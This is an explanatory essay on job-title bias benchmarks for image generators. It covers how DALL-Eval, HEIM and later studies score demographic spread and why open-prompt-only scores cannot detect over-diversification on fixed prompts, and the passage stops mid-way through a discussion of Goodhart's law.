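# Job-title bias benchmarks for image generators and how optimising for them can go wrong

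## How a job-title bias benchmark works

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. If the prompt is "a doctor", the model gives the doctor an apparent gender, skin tone and age that the prompt didn't mention. One picture isn't enough to infer much about the model, but a pattern appears over many pictures, and a job-title bias benchmark is a standard way to measure it. Researchers prompt the model for the same job many times, sort the pictured people by gender, race or skin tone, and compute the demographic spread, which is how evenly the people are distributed across those groups. They repeat this for a list of jobs and average the results.

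Classifiers and human raters can only judge the perceived gender or race of a generated face, because the face belongs to no real person and so has no true gender or race. Every figure in this field is therefore based on perceived attributes.

Prompts are either open or fixed. An open prompt, such as "a doctor", neither states nor implies the person's demographics. (Papers usually write "neutral" or "underspecified".) A fixed prompt settles at least one attribute through its words ("an actress"), a rule (the Catholic Church ordains only men, so "a Catholic priest" fixes gender) or a historical reference ("the Founding Fathers"). A prompt can fix one attribute and leave others open. For example, *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) pairs "an accountant" with "Male accountant", which leaves race open, and "an actuary" with "Black actuary", which leaves gender open.

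An image generator can make two errors with diversity. Under-diversification means showing too narrow a range of people when the prompt leaves the choice open, such as drawing a hundred doctors who are all white men. Over-diversification means varying an attribute that the prompt has settled, such as including a woman among the Founding Fathers. Researchers developed job-title benchmarks in response to under-diversification.

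### DALL-Eval step by step

*DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) is one of the earliest job-title bias tests for image generators, and later benchmarks still use its scoring. It is a good worked example because every step is simple.

A job-title bias benchmark starts with a list of jobs. Cho and colleagues chose 83, including accountant, writer, puppeteer and lexicographer. They put each job into the template "[subject] who works as a/an [job]", using "a man", "a woman" and "a person" as subjects, which gives 249 prompts. Three more prompts contain only the subject, for a total of 252. Each model generates nine images per prompt, or 2,268 images in all.

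Only the prompts that begin with "a person" leave gender unspecified, and only those count towards the gender score. The other two-thirds specify a gender. Cho and colleagues use them to compare clothing, and find that skirts appeared almost only for women and that suits and ties appeared more often for men. They also use all the prompts together to study skin tone.

The next step is to label each image by gender and skin tone. For gender, Cho and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the person looked male or female. *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL* reports 99.2% agreement with a human expert, who skipped any image in which the gender was unclear. For skin tone, the software finds the face, estimates the lighting to separate it from the colour of the skin, and picks the nearest of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone Scale.

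The benchmark uses the labels to calculate each group's share of the images, then compares those shares with a reference distribution, the set of shares it treats as unbiased. Cho and colleagues use an even split, with one half for each gender and one tenth for each skin tone. Others use labour statistics, and the choice is contested. Cho and colleagues measure the distance from the reference by mean absolute deviation, which is the difference between the observed and reference shares, ignoring the sign, averaged over the groups. For gender, an even split scores 0, and nine pictures of men score 0.5.

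The last step is to average the scores over prompts. Each prompt has to be scored first, because pooling all the pictures would make a model that draws only male engineers and only female library assistants look perfectly balanced. Cho and colleagues also publish a signed average, from −1 for all male to +1 for all female, in which opposite skews cancel in the same way. Of the three models they scored for social bias, Karlo has a signed average of −0.22, slightly nearer to zero than minDALL-E's −0.25, but its mean absolute deviation is 0.355 against minDALL-E's 0.198. Karlo's nine engineers were all men and its nine library assistants all women, so they offset each other in the signed average. The third model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, had a mean absolute deviation of 0.362.

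The minDALL-E score of 0.198 is less bad than it looks. No model can score zero, because nine pictures can't be split evenly between men and women, and chance alone will often produce a six-to-three split. If each picture were an independent coin toss between a man and a woman, the expected score would be about 0.14, which is a better baseline than zero for judging all three models. The score for minDALL-E is a little above that baseline, and the other two are far above it.

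The skin-tone scores can't be compared directly with the gender scores. With ten groups, the mean absolute deviation cannot exceed 0.18, the value for a model that draws a single tone every time. The three models scored between 0.169 and 0.171. Although lower than the gender scores, these are close to the maximum because nearly all the faces fell on tones 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale. The formula also ignores the order of the tones. A set of pictures split evenly between tones 5 and 6 scores 0.16, the same as a set split evenly between tones 1 and 10, though most people would call the second set far more varied.

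### From shares to a score

Two other formulas are common measures of spread. Here, $p_i$ is the share of pictures in group $i$, $r_i$ is that group's share in the reference distribution, and $k$ is the number of groups.

The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the observed shares and the reference shares. Take the gap for each group, square it, add up the squares and take the square root:

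$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (p_i - r_i)^2}$$

Zero means that the pictures match the reference exactly, and higher is worse.

Normalised Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the group of the next picture is. Multiply each share by its logarithm, add up, reverse the sign, and divide by the largest value that $k$ groups allow:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

A group with no pictures adds nothing to the sum. Here, a higher score means the pictures are spread more evenly across groups, from 0 when every picture shows the same group to 1 when all groups have equal shares.

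Suppose a model makes ten images of "a doctor", and a classifier labels eight male and two female. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from one half, so the L2 distance from equal shares is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.09}$, or about 0.42. The entropy is about 0.72. Other splits of ten images compare as follows.

| Men : women | Mean absolute deviation | L2 distance | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
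| 6 : 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 8 : 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 10 : 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |

With two groups and an even reference, all three measures rank the splits in the same order, but they differ in how heavily they penalise mild skew. Going from 5:5 to 6:4 covers a fifth of the maximum distance but lowers entropy by only 3%, so a benchmark that reports entropy will make slightly lopsided models look almost perfect.

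With three or more groups, the measures can disagree about which model is better. For example, one model might produce shares of 60, 20 and 20%, and another 50, 40 and 10%. The second model is better on L2 distance from equal shares (0.29 against 0.33, where lower is better), but the first is slightly better on entropy (0.865 against 0.859, where higher is better). This is because entropy penalises the near-absence of a group more heavily, and the second model has a group at 10%.

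The formulas also differ in the reference they use. Entropy always measures against equal shares, while the L2 distance can use any reference, and the choice can completely change the result. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) takes a figure of 22% women among surgeons from US labour statistics. If a generator produces eight men and two women for "a surgeon", the L2 distance is 0.42 from equal shares but only 0.03 from the labour figure.

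Even when papers use the same reference, they report results for the same pictures on different scales. *Ethical-Lens* (2024) adds up the absolute gaps from equal shares instead of averaging them, so an 8:2 split scores 0.6. Gupta and Brown count percentage points from 50, so the same split scores 30. Scores from different papers can't be compared without checking the formulas.

### Job titles before image generators

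Researchers used job titles to test software for bias long before image generators could produce convincing photographs. Job titles are convenient for this because they refer to a person without stating a demographic, and governments publish figures on who holds which job. Gupta and Brown cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found gender associations for occupations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words. In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published WinoBias, a test set for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The concern was that software would link "he" to a physician and "she" to a nurse more readily than the other way round.

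Researchers then ran similar tests on language models. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), a survey, describes how they prompted GPT-3 with occupations and measured how far its continuations leaned towards male or female words. Under the survey's general criterion, which also fits images, a model passes if its references to demographic groups closely match a reference distribution chosen in advance, such as equal shares for each group.

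The arithmetic also has a precedent in image search. In 2020, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues assessed the diversity of pictures of people in particular occupations. A year later, Jialu Wang, Yang Liu and Xin Eric Wang studied whether gender-neutral search queries return gender-neutral results. Their measure takes the first K images, subtracts the number of women from the number of men, and divides by the total number of men and women, so eight men and two women in the first ten give 0.6. Cho and colleagues used it to compare candidate gender classifiers, and their own signed average for generated pictures is the same fraction with the sign reversed. A search engine can run out of results because it retrieves existing photographs, whereas an image generator can produce as many pictures as the researcher is willing to pay for.

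### HEIM, and the score as a proxy

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, made the bias test one part of a much larger examination. HEIM, as the benchmark is known, covers 26 models and 12 aspects, among them image quality, toxicity and alignment, which here means how well the picture matches the prompt. Its bias prompts include occupations, partly from DALL-Eval, but also descriptions of people that may carry stereotypes, and a new set about mental disorders. (HEIM has a separate aspect with the name "fairness". It measures whether a model gets worse when the prompt changes gender or dialect, which is a different question.)

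HEIM's labelling is cruder than DALL-Eval's. It labels gender with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. When Cho and colleagues compared models on a standard set of photographs, CLIP identified gender correctly 66% of the time and BLIP-2 82%. According to *INFELM* (2025), HEIM labels skin tone by averaging the colour of the pixels that look like skin and picking the nearest Monk shade. This method does not correct for lighting, though Cho and colleagues found that doing so made their estimates more accurate.

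HEIM's summary table then reports win rates instead of distances. A model's win rate is the probability that it beats another model, picked at random, on a given measure. This puts all the aspects on one scale, but it doesn't show how large the skew is. A model with a win rate of 1 has the least skew of the 26, but that skew may still be large.

minDALL-E achieved exactly that on gender bias. On alignment its win rate was 0.154, third from the bottom. DALL-E 2, from OpenAI, came out nearly the other way round, with 0.971 on alignment and 0.1 on gender bias. Lee and colleagues remark that models with less bias and toxicity may not do best on alignment or photorealism. The table cannot show why. One possibility is that a weaker model reproduces every association in its training data less faithfully, the stereotypes along with the rest.

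The goal of a job-title bias benchmark is something like a model that depicts people fairly and sensibly whatever the prompt. Nobody can measure that directly, so the benchmark uses demographic spread across a list of job titles as a proxy. Hardly anyone wants an even split of pictured plumbers for its own sake. Proxies are often good enough while people only observe them. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it, because the easiest way to raise the number may do little for the goal. minDALL-E's results show that a model can be at the top on the proxy and near the bottom on a quality that any user would also want. They are not an example of Goodhart's law, since nothing in HEIM suggests that anyone had tuned the model for the bias score.

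### Benchmarks since 2025

DALL-Eval and HEIM tested models that are now several generations old, but newer studies still use the procedure. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), mainly a study of how image generators misrepresent national cultures, includes a test of 12 occupations derived from WinoBias. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of the base prompt for each job, and five image generators each produced ten pictures per job. Athletes, CEOs, developers and police officers were mostly male, while nurses, models, hairdressers and librarians were heavily female. Only teachers were near parity. Light skin dominated in most of the jobs. The paper describes the prompts as strictly gender-neutral, but one of the paraphrases for "model" asks for minimalist makeup, so it is probably not fully neutral. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) looked at skin tone across 30 occupations and found that more than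 two-thirds of the people in its pictures of high-status jobs such as doctor and CEO had light skin.

Gupta and Brown applied the procedure to four generations of Stable Diffusion, with more pictures per job than most. They used 20 jobs, five templates and 20 images per template, so each job has 100 pictures from each model and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 33 for nine pictures. Their classifier labelled 76.4% of the 8,000 images male. The average distance from an even split rose from 28.9 points in the oldest model, SD 1.5, to 32.5 in SDXL, then fell to 29.1 in SD 3 Medium. The average skew per job therefore hardly changed between the oldest and newest models, although the overall share of men fell from 77.0% to 70.1%, which on its own would look like progress.

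The five templates let Gupta and Brown check how much the wording matters. Two open prompts, such as "a headshot of" a librarian and a librarian "at work", may produce different mixes of people. The standard deviation of the share of men across templates was 9.6 percentage points in SD 1.5 and 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. Some of this variation may be chance, since with 20 pictures per template, a model that shows men and women equally often would vary by about 11 points even if wording had no effect. The variation is still a reason to distrust a benchmark that uses only one template.

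*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) has the largest job list of these recent tests. It gave five models prompts for 151 occupations in English and German, with four images per prompt, and scored gender using DALL-Eval's mean absolute deviation. DALL-E 3 did best at 0.195, and SD 3 Medium scored 0.381. The paper also gives a score of 0.198 for DALL-E 2, but in DALL-Eval that score belongs to minDALL-E, a different model from a different developer. The 0.198 would imply almost no change from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, whereas HEIM found DALL-E 2 to be among the most skewed models on gender.

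Klassert and colleagues also report that no model reached their "random" baseline, for which they drew shares from a bell curve around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1. Such a curve gives a score of about 0.08, while four coin tosses give about 0.19 on average. If they score each prompt separately, even a perfectly balanced model would miss the baseline on prompts that show a single face, and DALL-E 3's score of 0.195 may be mostly sampling noise.

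Unlike most English job titles, German ones have grammatical gender, which complicates the German half of the test. "Buchhalter" is the masculine form of "accountant" and also the general one, while "Buchhalterin" can only refer to a woman, so its grammar alone makes it a fixed prompt. Klassert and colleagues generated pictures for the feminine forms too, but left them out of the score because equal shares of men and women would be the wrong target.

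## The case for scoring demographic spread on job titles

The people who build job-title benchmarks start from a difference between words and pictures. The sentence "The doctor administered the test", an example from *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), leaves the doctor's gender open, but a picture of the same scene has to show it. If a prompt doesn't specify gender and an image generator makes ninety of a hundred doctors men, the prompt doesn't explain the skew, so the explanation has to lie in the model and how its developer trained it.

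Benchmark designers choose job titles because stereotypes about work can harm people. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) cite research indicating that career stereotypes reinforce the sorting of men and women into different jobs and unequal pay within the same job. People's beliefs about their own abilities also affect which careers they consider. The paper draws on cultivation theory, the idea from television research that repeated portrayals shape viewers' beliefs about the world.

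The test is also easy to repeat and needs little hardware. Gupta and Brown made their 8,000 pictures on a single consumer graphics card. They gave every model the same 20 random seeds, the numbers that set a picture's starting noise, and published their code so others can run the same prompts on new models.

The case for scoring spread doesn't depend on an even split being the right target, because some skews are hard to defend against any reference distribution. Gupta and Brown's results show this. In US labour statistics, the average share of women across their 20 jobs is almost exactly 50%, so the labour figures and an even split agree for the list as a whole. Yet the models drew men about three-quarters of the time. Women are 48% of US scientists but between 1 and 18% of the generated ones, depending on the model. Exaggerated stereotypes don't fully explain the skew, because 57.6% of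 the pictures showed men even in the ten jobs that Gupta and Brown class as historically female. Women make up 92% of US hair stylists but 31% of those drawn by SDXL, the third of the four Stable Diffusion generations.

### The first audits

Three studies from 2023 did much to establish the case. Federico Bianchi and colleagues tested an early version of Stable Diffusion on ten occupations, with 100 pictures for each. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) describe the labelling method in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. Bianchi and colleagues took real photographs of men, women, and White, Black and Asian people, used CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each group. They then assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. The model drew several of the most prestigious and best-paid professions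 as White. In *Stable Bias*, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues tested several models on about 150 occupations. Gupta and Brown report that the study found men and White people dominated throughout.

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared generated pictures with US labour statistics for 2022 and with a study of Google's image results in 2020. They prompted DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion with one job at a time and kept the first 50 pictures that contained people. Three paid annotators labelled each person's gender, race and age, and the majority label counted.

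The share of women came within five percentage points of the labour figure for only eight of 43 jobs in DALL-E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. Some misses are due to chance. With 50 pictures per job, even a model that matched the workforce perfectly would fall outside that range about half the time for an evenly mixed job, and less often for a lopsided one. But it should still have come within five points for more than twenty jobs. The results for race were starker, with no Black workers in 72% of the jobs for DALL-E 2 and 37% for Stable Diffusion. If one in ten workers in a job were Black, a random sample of 50 would include none only about once in 200 tries.

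Across jobs, the share of women in the models' images correlated strongly with the labour figures, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Both models put the jobs in roughly the right order, from most male to most female, but they often exaggerated the imbalance. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost no men as nurses or housekeepers. But Stable Diffusion drew more female pilots and police officers than expected from the labour figures. Naik and Nushi still judged both models a step back from image search, where the distortion was mild. Kay and colleagues had estimated that a job with 50% women would have about 45% women in its pictures in Google's 2013 results.

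The default demographic spread matters even though users can specify a gender, because they may not get what they ask for. When Naik and Nushi asked Stable Diffusion for "a male administrative assistant", 60% of the pictures showed women, and "a female police officer" produced men 24% of the time. A classifier labelled the pictures, so some of these may be labelling errors, and newer models probably follow such prompts better. But users also have to notice the skew before they can correct it, which is hard for someone who needs only one picture of a doctor.

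At least for gender, AlDahoul and colleagues have evidence against another objection, that the model only reflects its training data. When they asked SDXL for "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, 65% of the people were men. Men and women were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the collection of web images that they describe as its training data. The sample included only high-resolution images whose captions contained a word such as "person" or "woman", so it may not represent the whole collection. The model doesn't simply enlarge every majority in its training data either, since White people made up 63% of the sample but only 47% of the people in the generated pictures.

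### How newer models do

The models in those audits are now old, and most of the large recent studies also test models from 2024 or earlier. Even in Gupta and Brown's September 2026 paper, the newest model with a full set of pictures is SD 3 Medium. The paper also includes a small trial of GPT-image-1, a newer OpenAI model, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. On average, 70% of the people shown were men, compared with 84% for the four older models on the same jobs. (The paper gives 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 pictures.) All 20 construction workers and 16 of the 20 programmers were men. With so few pictures, each job has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, so the improvement is plausible but its size is very uncertain.

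Other recent studies have also found bias. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated pictures, includes portraits that Midjourney made from the names of 67 occupations. Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of them, although women make up 47.1% of employed people in the United States. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, tested DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 on jobs in science and technology. Prompts in the German pair form, which names the female and male versions of the job side by side, reduced the skew, but men were still over-represented. Klassert and colleagues found systematic bias in newer models too, and tests with DivBench, which counts both kinds of diversity error, showed that under-diversification was still common.

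*BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models and found all of them fairly balanced by sex except Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest, while racial diversity remained poor. But one of the eight, SDXL, drew 81% men in Gupta and Brown's test. AlDahoul and colleagues also found SDXL heavily skewed, in a test with 10,000 pictures for each of 32 jobs. In 16 of the jobs, including doctor and professor, men made up 90% of the pictures. Different prompts, classifiers or formulas may explain the conflict, but it still weakens the claim that the test makes models comparable, except within a single study that treats every model the same way.

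There is no such conflict on race. Gupta and Brown found that the share of White people rose from 56.7% to 62.0% over the four generations, while the share of men fell.

### Whether the pictures change what people believe

The case for the benchmark depends largely on skewed pictures affecting the people who see them. The earliest direct test, by Kay and colleagues, used ordinary search results. Participants estimated what percentage of workers in a job were women, then two weeks later saw a page of eight image results whose gender mix the researchers had chosen, and estimated the percentage again. The mix determined about 7% of the new estimate, while the earlier estimate accounted for about 80%. Replacing eight men with eight women would therefore raise someone's estimate by about seven percentage points, and going from 45% women to 50% would raise it by about a third of a point. Participants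 answered straight after seeing the pictures, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 423 people from a nationally representative US sample. Each participant looked up 22 occupations, either in Google Images or as text in Google News, and rated how strongly they associated each one with women or men, from −1 to 1. A control group searched for unrelated items, such as apples and guitars. Ratings in the image group were 0.06 further from neutral than in the text and control groups, which were practically identical. For some jobs the gap was much larger. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after images. The image group also scored higher than the control group on a test of implicit bias, but Guilbeault and colleagues call that result only suggestive. The experiment compared pictures with text, so it doesn't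 show how people would respond to a more balanced set of pictures, which is what a better benchmark score is supposed to reflect.

Unlike those two experiments, two later ones used AI-generated images. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the pictures, while men of all races make up 44.3% of US financial managers. In an experiment with 100 participants, people repeatedly chose which of six real faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made the choices again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups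 was statistically significant and of moderate size (0.46 standard deviations). One weakness is that participants knew the pictures were meant to show financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

AlDahoul and colleagues came closest to testing the change that a benchmark encourages. They showed people six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors and asked what percentage of that profession in the US are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Whether the label credited the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference. The results for race were weaker. Seeing six White chefs, dietitians or journalists had no significant effect on estimates of how many are White, though seeing one person from each of six races lowered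 them. The samples could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so the study could have missed a small effect of the all-White sets. The lower estimates, which the paper describes as reduced bias, are more accurate only if people had been guessing too high, and a set with one White person in six could push estimates well below the truth.

Skewed pictures may also affect which images people use. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick a picture for a business presentation, the participants tended to match the majority gender in the job. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults, in which people made fewer biased choices when the AI content was less stereotypical. Being aware of the stereotypes didn't stop people from choosing harmless stereotypes.

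The experiments make it likely that pictures of workers shift beliefs about who does a job. The shifts are mostly small, and researchers measured nearly all of them within minutes. None followed anyone to a career choice or a hiring decision. Defenders can reply that a small effect adds up over a very large audience. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 10 million Stable Diffusion users making millions of images a day.

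### "An audit, not a target"

Goodhart's law applies to measures that people optimise. Defenders of job-title benchmarks can answer that the benchmarks are audits, which look for faults and report them, and that nobody has to train a model on the results. This is largely right for the early studies. Nothing suggests that Stable Diffusion's developers had tuned it for these scores, so the skew that the auditors found is unlikely to have come from such tuning.

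The authors are often careful about what their numbers mean, too. Naik and Nushi warn that a model that matches the labour statistics isn't necessarily fair, because the workforce is itself the product of bias. They take a match only as a sign that the model isn't making things worse. Gupta and Brown mark 16 of their 80 combinations of job and model as too close to an even split to call, and acknowledge that one person checked their classifier on just 50 pictures. Kay and colleagues say a search engine could keep the stereotypes, match the workforce or balance the genders, and they recommend none of these options.

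But audits are meant to change what developers do. Naik and Nushi write that their results should inform technology and policy makers, and Gupta and Brown recommend testing every deployed version of a model. OpenAI has published demographic shares for its own image generation. A company that publishes such a number has a reason to improve it, and the caveats in the original papers don't limit how it does so.

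AlDahoul and colleagues measured SDXL's skew and, in the same paper, built a corrected version called SDXL-Inc. They generated pictures of 21 jobs for each of twelve combinations of race and gender, and used each batch to train a separate small adjustment to the model's weights. For every new picture, SDXL-Inc picks one of the twelve adjustments at random, with equal odds unless the user sets others. Across eight jobs and eight other descriptions, such as "intelligent" and "criminal", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7, which means a nearly even split for each. Four of the jobs and all eight descriptions were absent from the training pictures. SDXL had drawn no White people for "terrorist", and SDXL-Inc spread the pictures much more evenly across races.

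Defenders can fairly count this as a success, since every one of those prompts was open and the skews were bad. But as AlDahoul and colleagues describe it, the random draw depends only on the target shares, not the prompt, so SDXL-Inc gets its near-perfect scores without checking whether a prompt is open.

In the same paper, AlDahoul and colleagues also found a fault that counting groups can't detect. SDXL's Middle Eastern faces looked more alike than those of any other race, and in the sample they inspected, all the men had beards. A model could give every race an equal share of images and still draw each race as a single type. People who saw six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, so this fault affects beliefs much as skewed images of a job do. AlDahoul and colleagues had to train a second model, SDXL-Div, to address it.

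The "audit, not target" reply therefore holds better for bad scores than for good ones. If a model draws 97 of 100 programmers as men, that is evidence of a fault whether or not its developer was tracking the score. A good score is harder to interpret once developers know the test. SD 3 Medium drew 45% of its teachers as men, down from 76–83% in the three earlier models, but the share of its pilots drawn as men rose from 80–88% to 98%. Gupta and Brown suspect that somebody corrected particular jobs. A change in the training data could have had the same effect by accident, and we can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

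## The case that the score cannot detect diversity in the wrong place

SDXL-Inc draws race and gender at random, and its near-perfect scores come entirely from open prompts. These scores don't measure whether the model would also put women among the Founding Fathers. Every benchmark that consists only of open prompts has this gap, which matters most when a developer tunes a model to score well on such a benchmark.

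### Why two very different models get the same score

A job-title score is an average over a list of prompts. Call the list $O$, the number of prompts on it $|O|$, and the normalised entropy of the pictures for prompt $x$ $H(x)$. The score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{x \in O} H(x)$$

This sum includes no pictures for fixed prompts, so $S$ would stay the same however a developer changed what the model draws for "an actress" or "the Founding Fathers". Replacing entropy with L2 distance or mean absolute deviation makes no difference, because the list of prompts still leaves out the fixed ones. A longer job list or more pictures per job would only measure the same behaviour more precisely.

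A developer who wants the highest possible $S$ could ignore the prompt and pick a gender at random, with even odds, for every picture. This gives an even split for "a doctor" and every other job on the list, apart from sampling noise, which lowers the average entropy to about 0.92 with ten pictures per prompt and 0.99 with 100. The developer could instead check whether the prompt leaves gender open, and randomise only if it does. Both methods do the same thing on open prompts, so they get the same score.

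The benchmark doesn't penalise unconditional diversity, though it doesn't score it above context-aware diversification either. Developers therefore have to choose between the two methods on other grounds, such as cost. Unconditional diversity, which ignores the prompt, is cheaper to build.

In *Beyond Overcorrection*, the paper that introduced DivBench, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built both a context-blind and a context-aware version. The context-blind version steers each picture towards "male" or "female" with equal probability, and does the same for race. For the context-aware version, they had Meta's language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt, several times per prompt, and used a majority vote to decide which attributes to vary. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for shifting a model's pictures towards chosen attributes without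 retraining it, also needs an extra component to account for context, a "prompt-aware gating mechanism" that skips prompts which already specify the attribute. Adding such a gate does not raise a job-title score, because a gate that works properly has no effect on prompts that leave the attribute open.

A gate that works badly can even lower the score. If it wrongly treats one open job in 20 as fixed and the model draws only women for that job, the average entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.95. A model that randomises everything can't make this mistake. The two methods score the same when both work perfectly, but a context-aware method that sometimes misreads the prompt scores slightly lower than the context-blind one. This disadvantage needn't be large in practice. Of the methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared, the one that covered the widest range of expected groups was context-aware,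 using the language model's answers to rewrite the prompt.

A coin toss gets the maximum score only if the benchmark treats equal shares as unbiased. If the reference is the US labour figure of 22% women among surgeons, the coin toss misses it by an L2 distance of about 0.40, and the developer needs a table with a target for each job. Using the table still doesn't require reading the rest of the prompt. If the word "surgeon" alone triggered it, about a fifth of the pictures for "a male surgeon" would show women, and the score wouldn't change.

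### A worked example with three models

Three hypothetical image generators differ only in how they choose a person's gender. Model A picks at random on every prompt, even when the prompt determines the gender. Model B picks at random when the prompt leaves gender open and otherwise follows the prompt. Model C also follows prompts that determine the gender, but it draws one gender 90% of the time when the prompt leaves gender open.

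| Model | Entropy on job titles | Accuracy on fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A: random on every prompt | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B: random on open prompts only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: 90/10 on open prompts | 0.47 | 1.0 |

The figure of 0.47 for C is the entropy of a 9:1 split. The accuracy for A is 0.5 because a coin toss gives the right gender half the time. (These are the values that the models would approach over many pictures.)

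B is at least as good as the others on both measures, so everyone should prefer it. A has the same job-title score as B, and C scores far lower. A developer choosing between A and C by this score alone would pick A, although half its pictures of "an actress" show a man.

That doesn't prove that A is worse than C overall. If we weight the two columns by how often users send each kind of prompt, and $w$ is the share of prompts that are fixed, A gets $1 - 0.5w$ and C gets $0.47 + 0.53w$, so A does better as long as $w$ is below about 51%. This treats a point of entropy as worth the same as a point of accuracy, which is hard to justify. Someone who asks for a pope and gets a woman may mind more than someone who asks for a doctor and gets a man. But the argument against the score doesn't depend on the weights, because A does worse than B for any $w$ above zero, and the score can't detect this.

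Model A is wrong more often when a prompt determines more than gender. If it also chose among four racial groups at random, it would get race right a quarter of the time, and both race and gender right an eighth of the time. In group scenes, errors are even more common because the model picks each person's gender separately. If a picture of the Founding Fathers contains five people, all five will be men in only one picture out of 32. A model with this fault would get historical group portraits wrong almost every time and still have a perfect job-title score.

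DALL-Eval already includes prompts that begin with "a man" or "a woman", and the pictures generated from them could expose Model A. But its gender score leaves those prompts out, so a model could draw women for half of the "a man" prompts without changing its score.

### How much the gap matters

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that no test measures everything, and that other tests check whether a picture matches its prompt. HEIM, for instance, reports bias and alignment separately. A developer who ran both kinds of test, with enough fixed prompts in the alignment test, would notice that something was wrong with Model A. This is a fair defence of the job-title score as one measurement among several, but it works only if someone looks at both results and the alignment test includes prompts such as "a pope", which imply the gender without stating it. Friedrich and colleagues observed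 that models do better when the wording is explicit, as in "firewoman".

They also found that nearly all the models they tested rarely introduced the wrong demographics on fixed prompts. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which was also the best at showing a range of people on open prompts. One model isn't much evidence of a pattern, but it shows that a commercial product can show a wide range of people on open prompts and still make mistakes on fixed ones. For most of the models in that test, under-diversification was by far the bigger problem, and a job-title score can detect that. The indifference argument is therefore more about what could happen to models that developers tune for spread than about the models that the early auditors tested.

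Testing more kinds of open prompt wouldn't solve the problem. *HoloFair* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for a "blind spot", because they cover only default prompts such as "a person" or prompts about occupations. It measures fairness by whether the distribution of people stays consistent across contexts. That could reveal stereotypes that a job list misses, but consistency alone wouldn't detect the problem with Model A, which draws the same mix of people in every context.

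Bias benchmarks for language models have a similar problem. According to *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), many "can be perfectly resolved by racially color-blind models", meaning models that treat every group identically. But the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. In one of the paper's examples, Claude, Anthropic's language model, answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. A language model that never distinguishes between groups and an image generator that always randomises them can both get full marks without checking whether the prompt calls for that approach.

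### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A remedy for one kind may do nothing for another, so it matters which of them apply here.

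Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In their simplest model, the measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus random error:

$$M = G + \text{error}$$

If a developer picks the version of a model with the highest score, that version is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score, so its true quality will tend to be lower than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any imperfect measure. It happens with job-title scores, especially those based on nine or ten pictures per job, and larger samples reduce it. But it can't explain Model A's score, which would equal Model B's even with a million pictures per job.

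Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds over the usual range of a measure breaks down at extreme values. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Something similar happens with job-title scores. Among models that nobody has tuned for diversity, a more even split of doctors probably doesn't come with female popes, because the model still follows the associations in its training data. But a model is unlikely to reach a nearly perfect split on every job unless someone has intervened, and the intervention may also affect fixed prompts, such as those for a pope.

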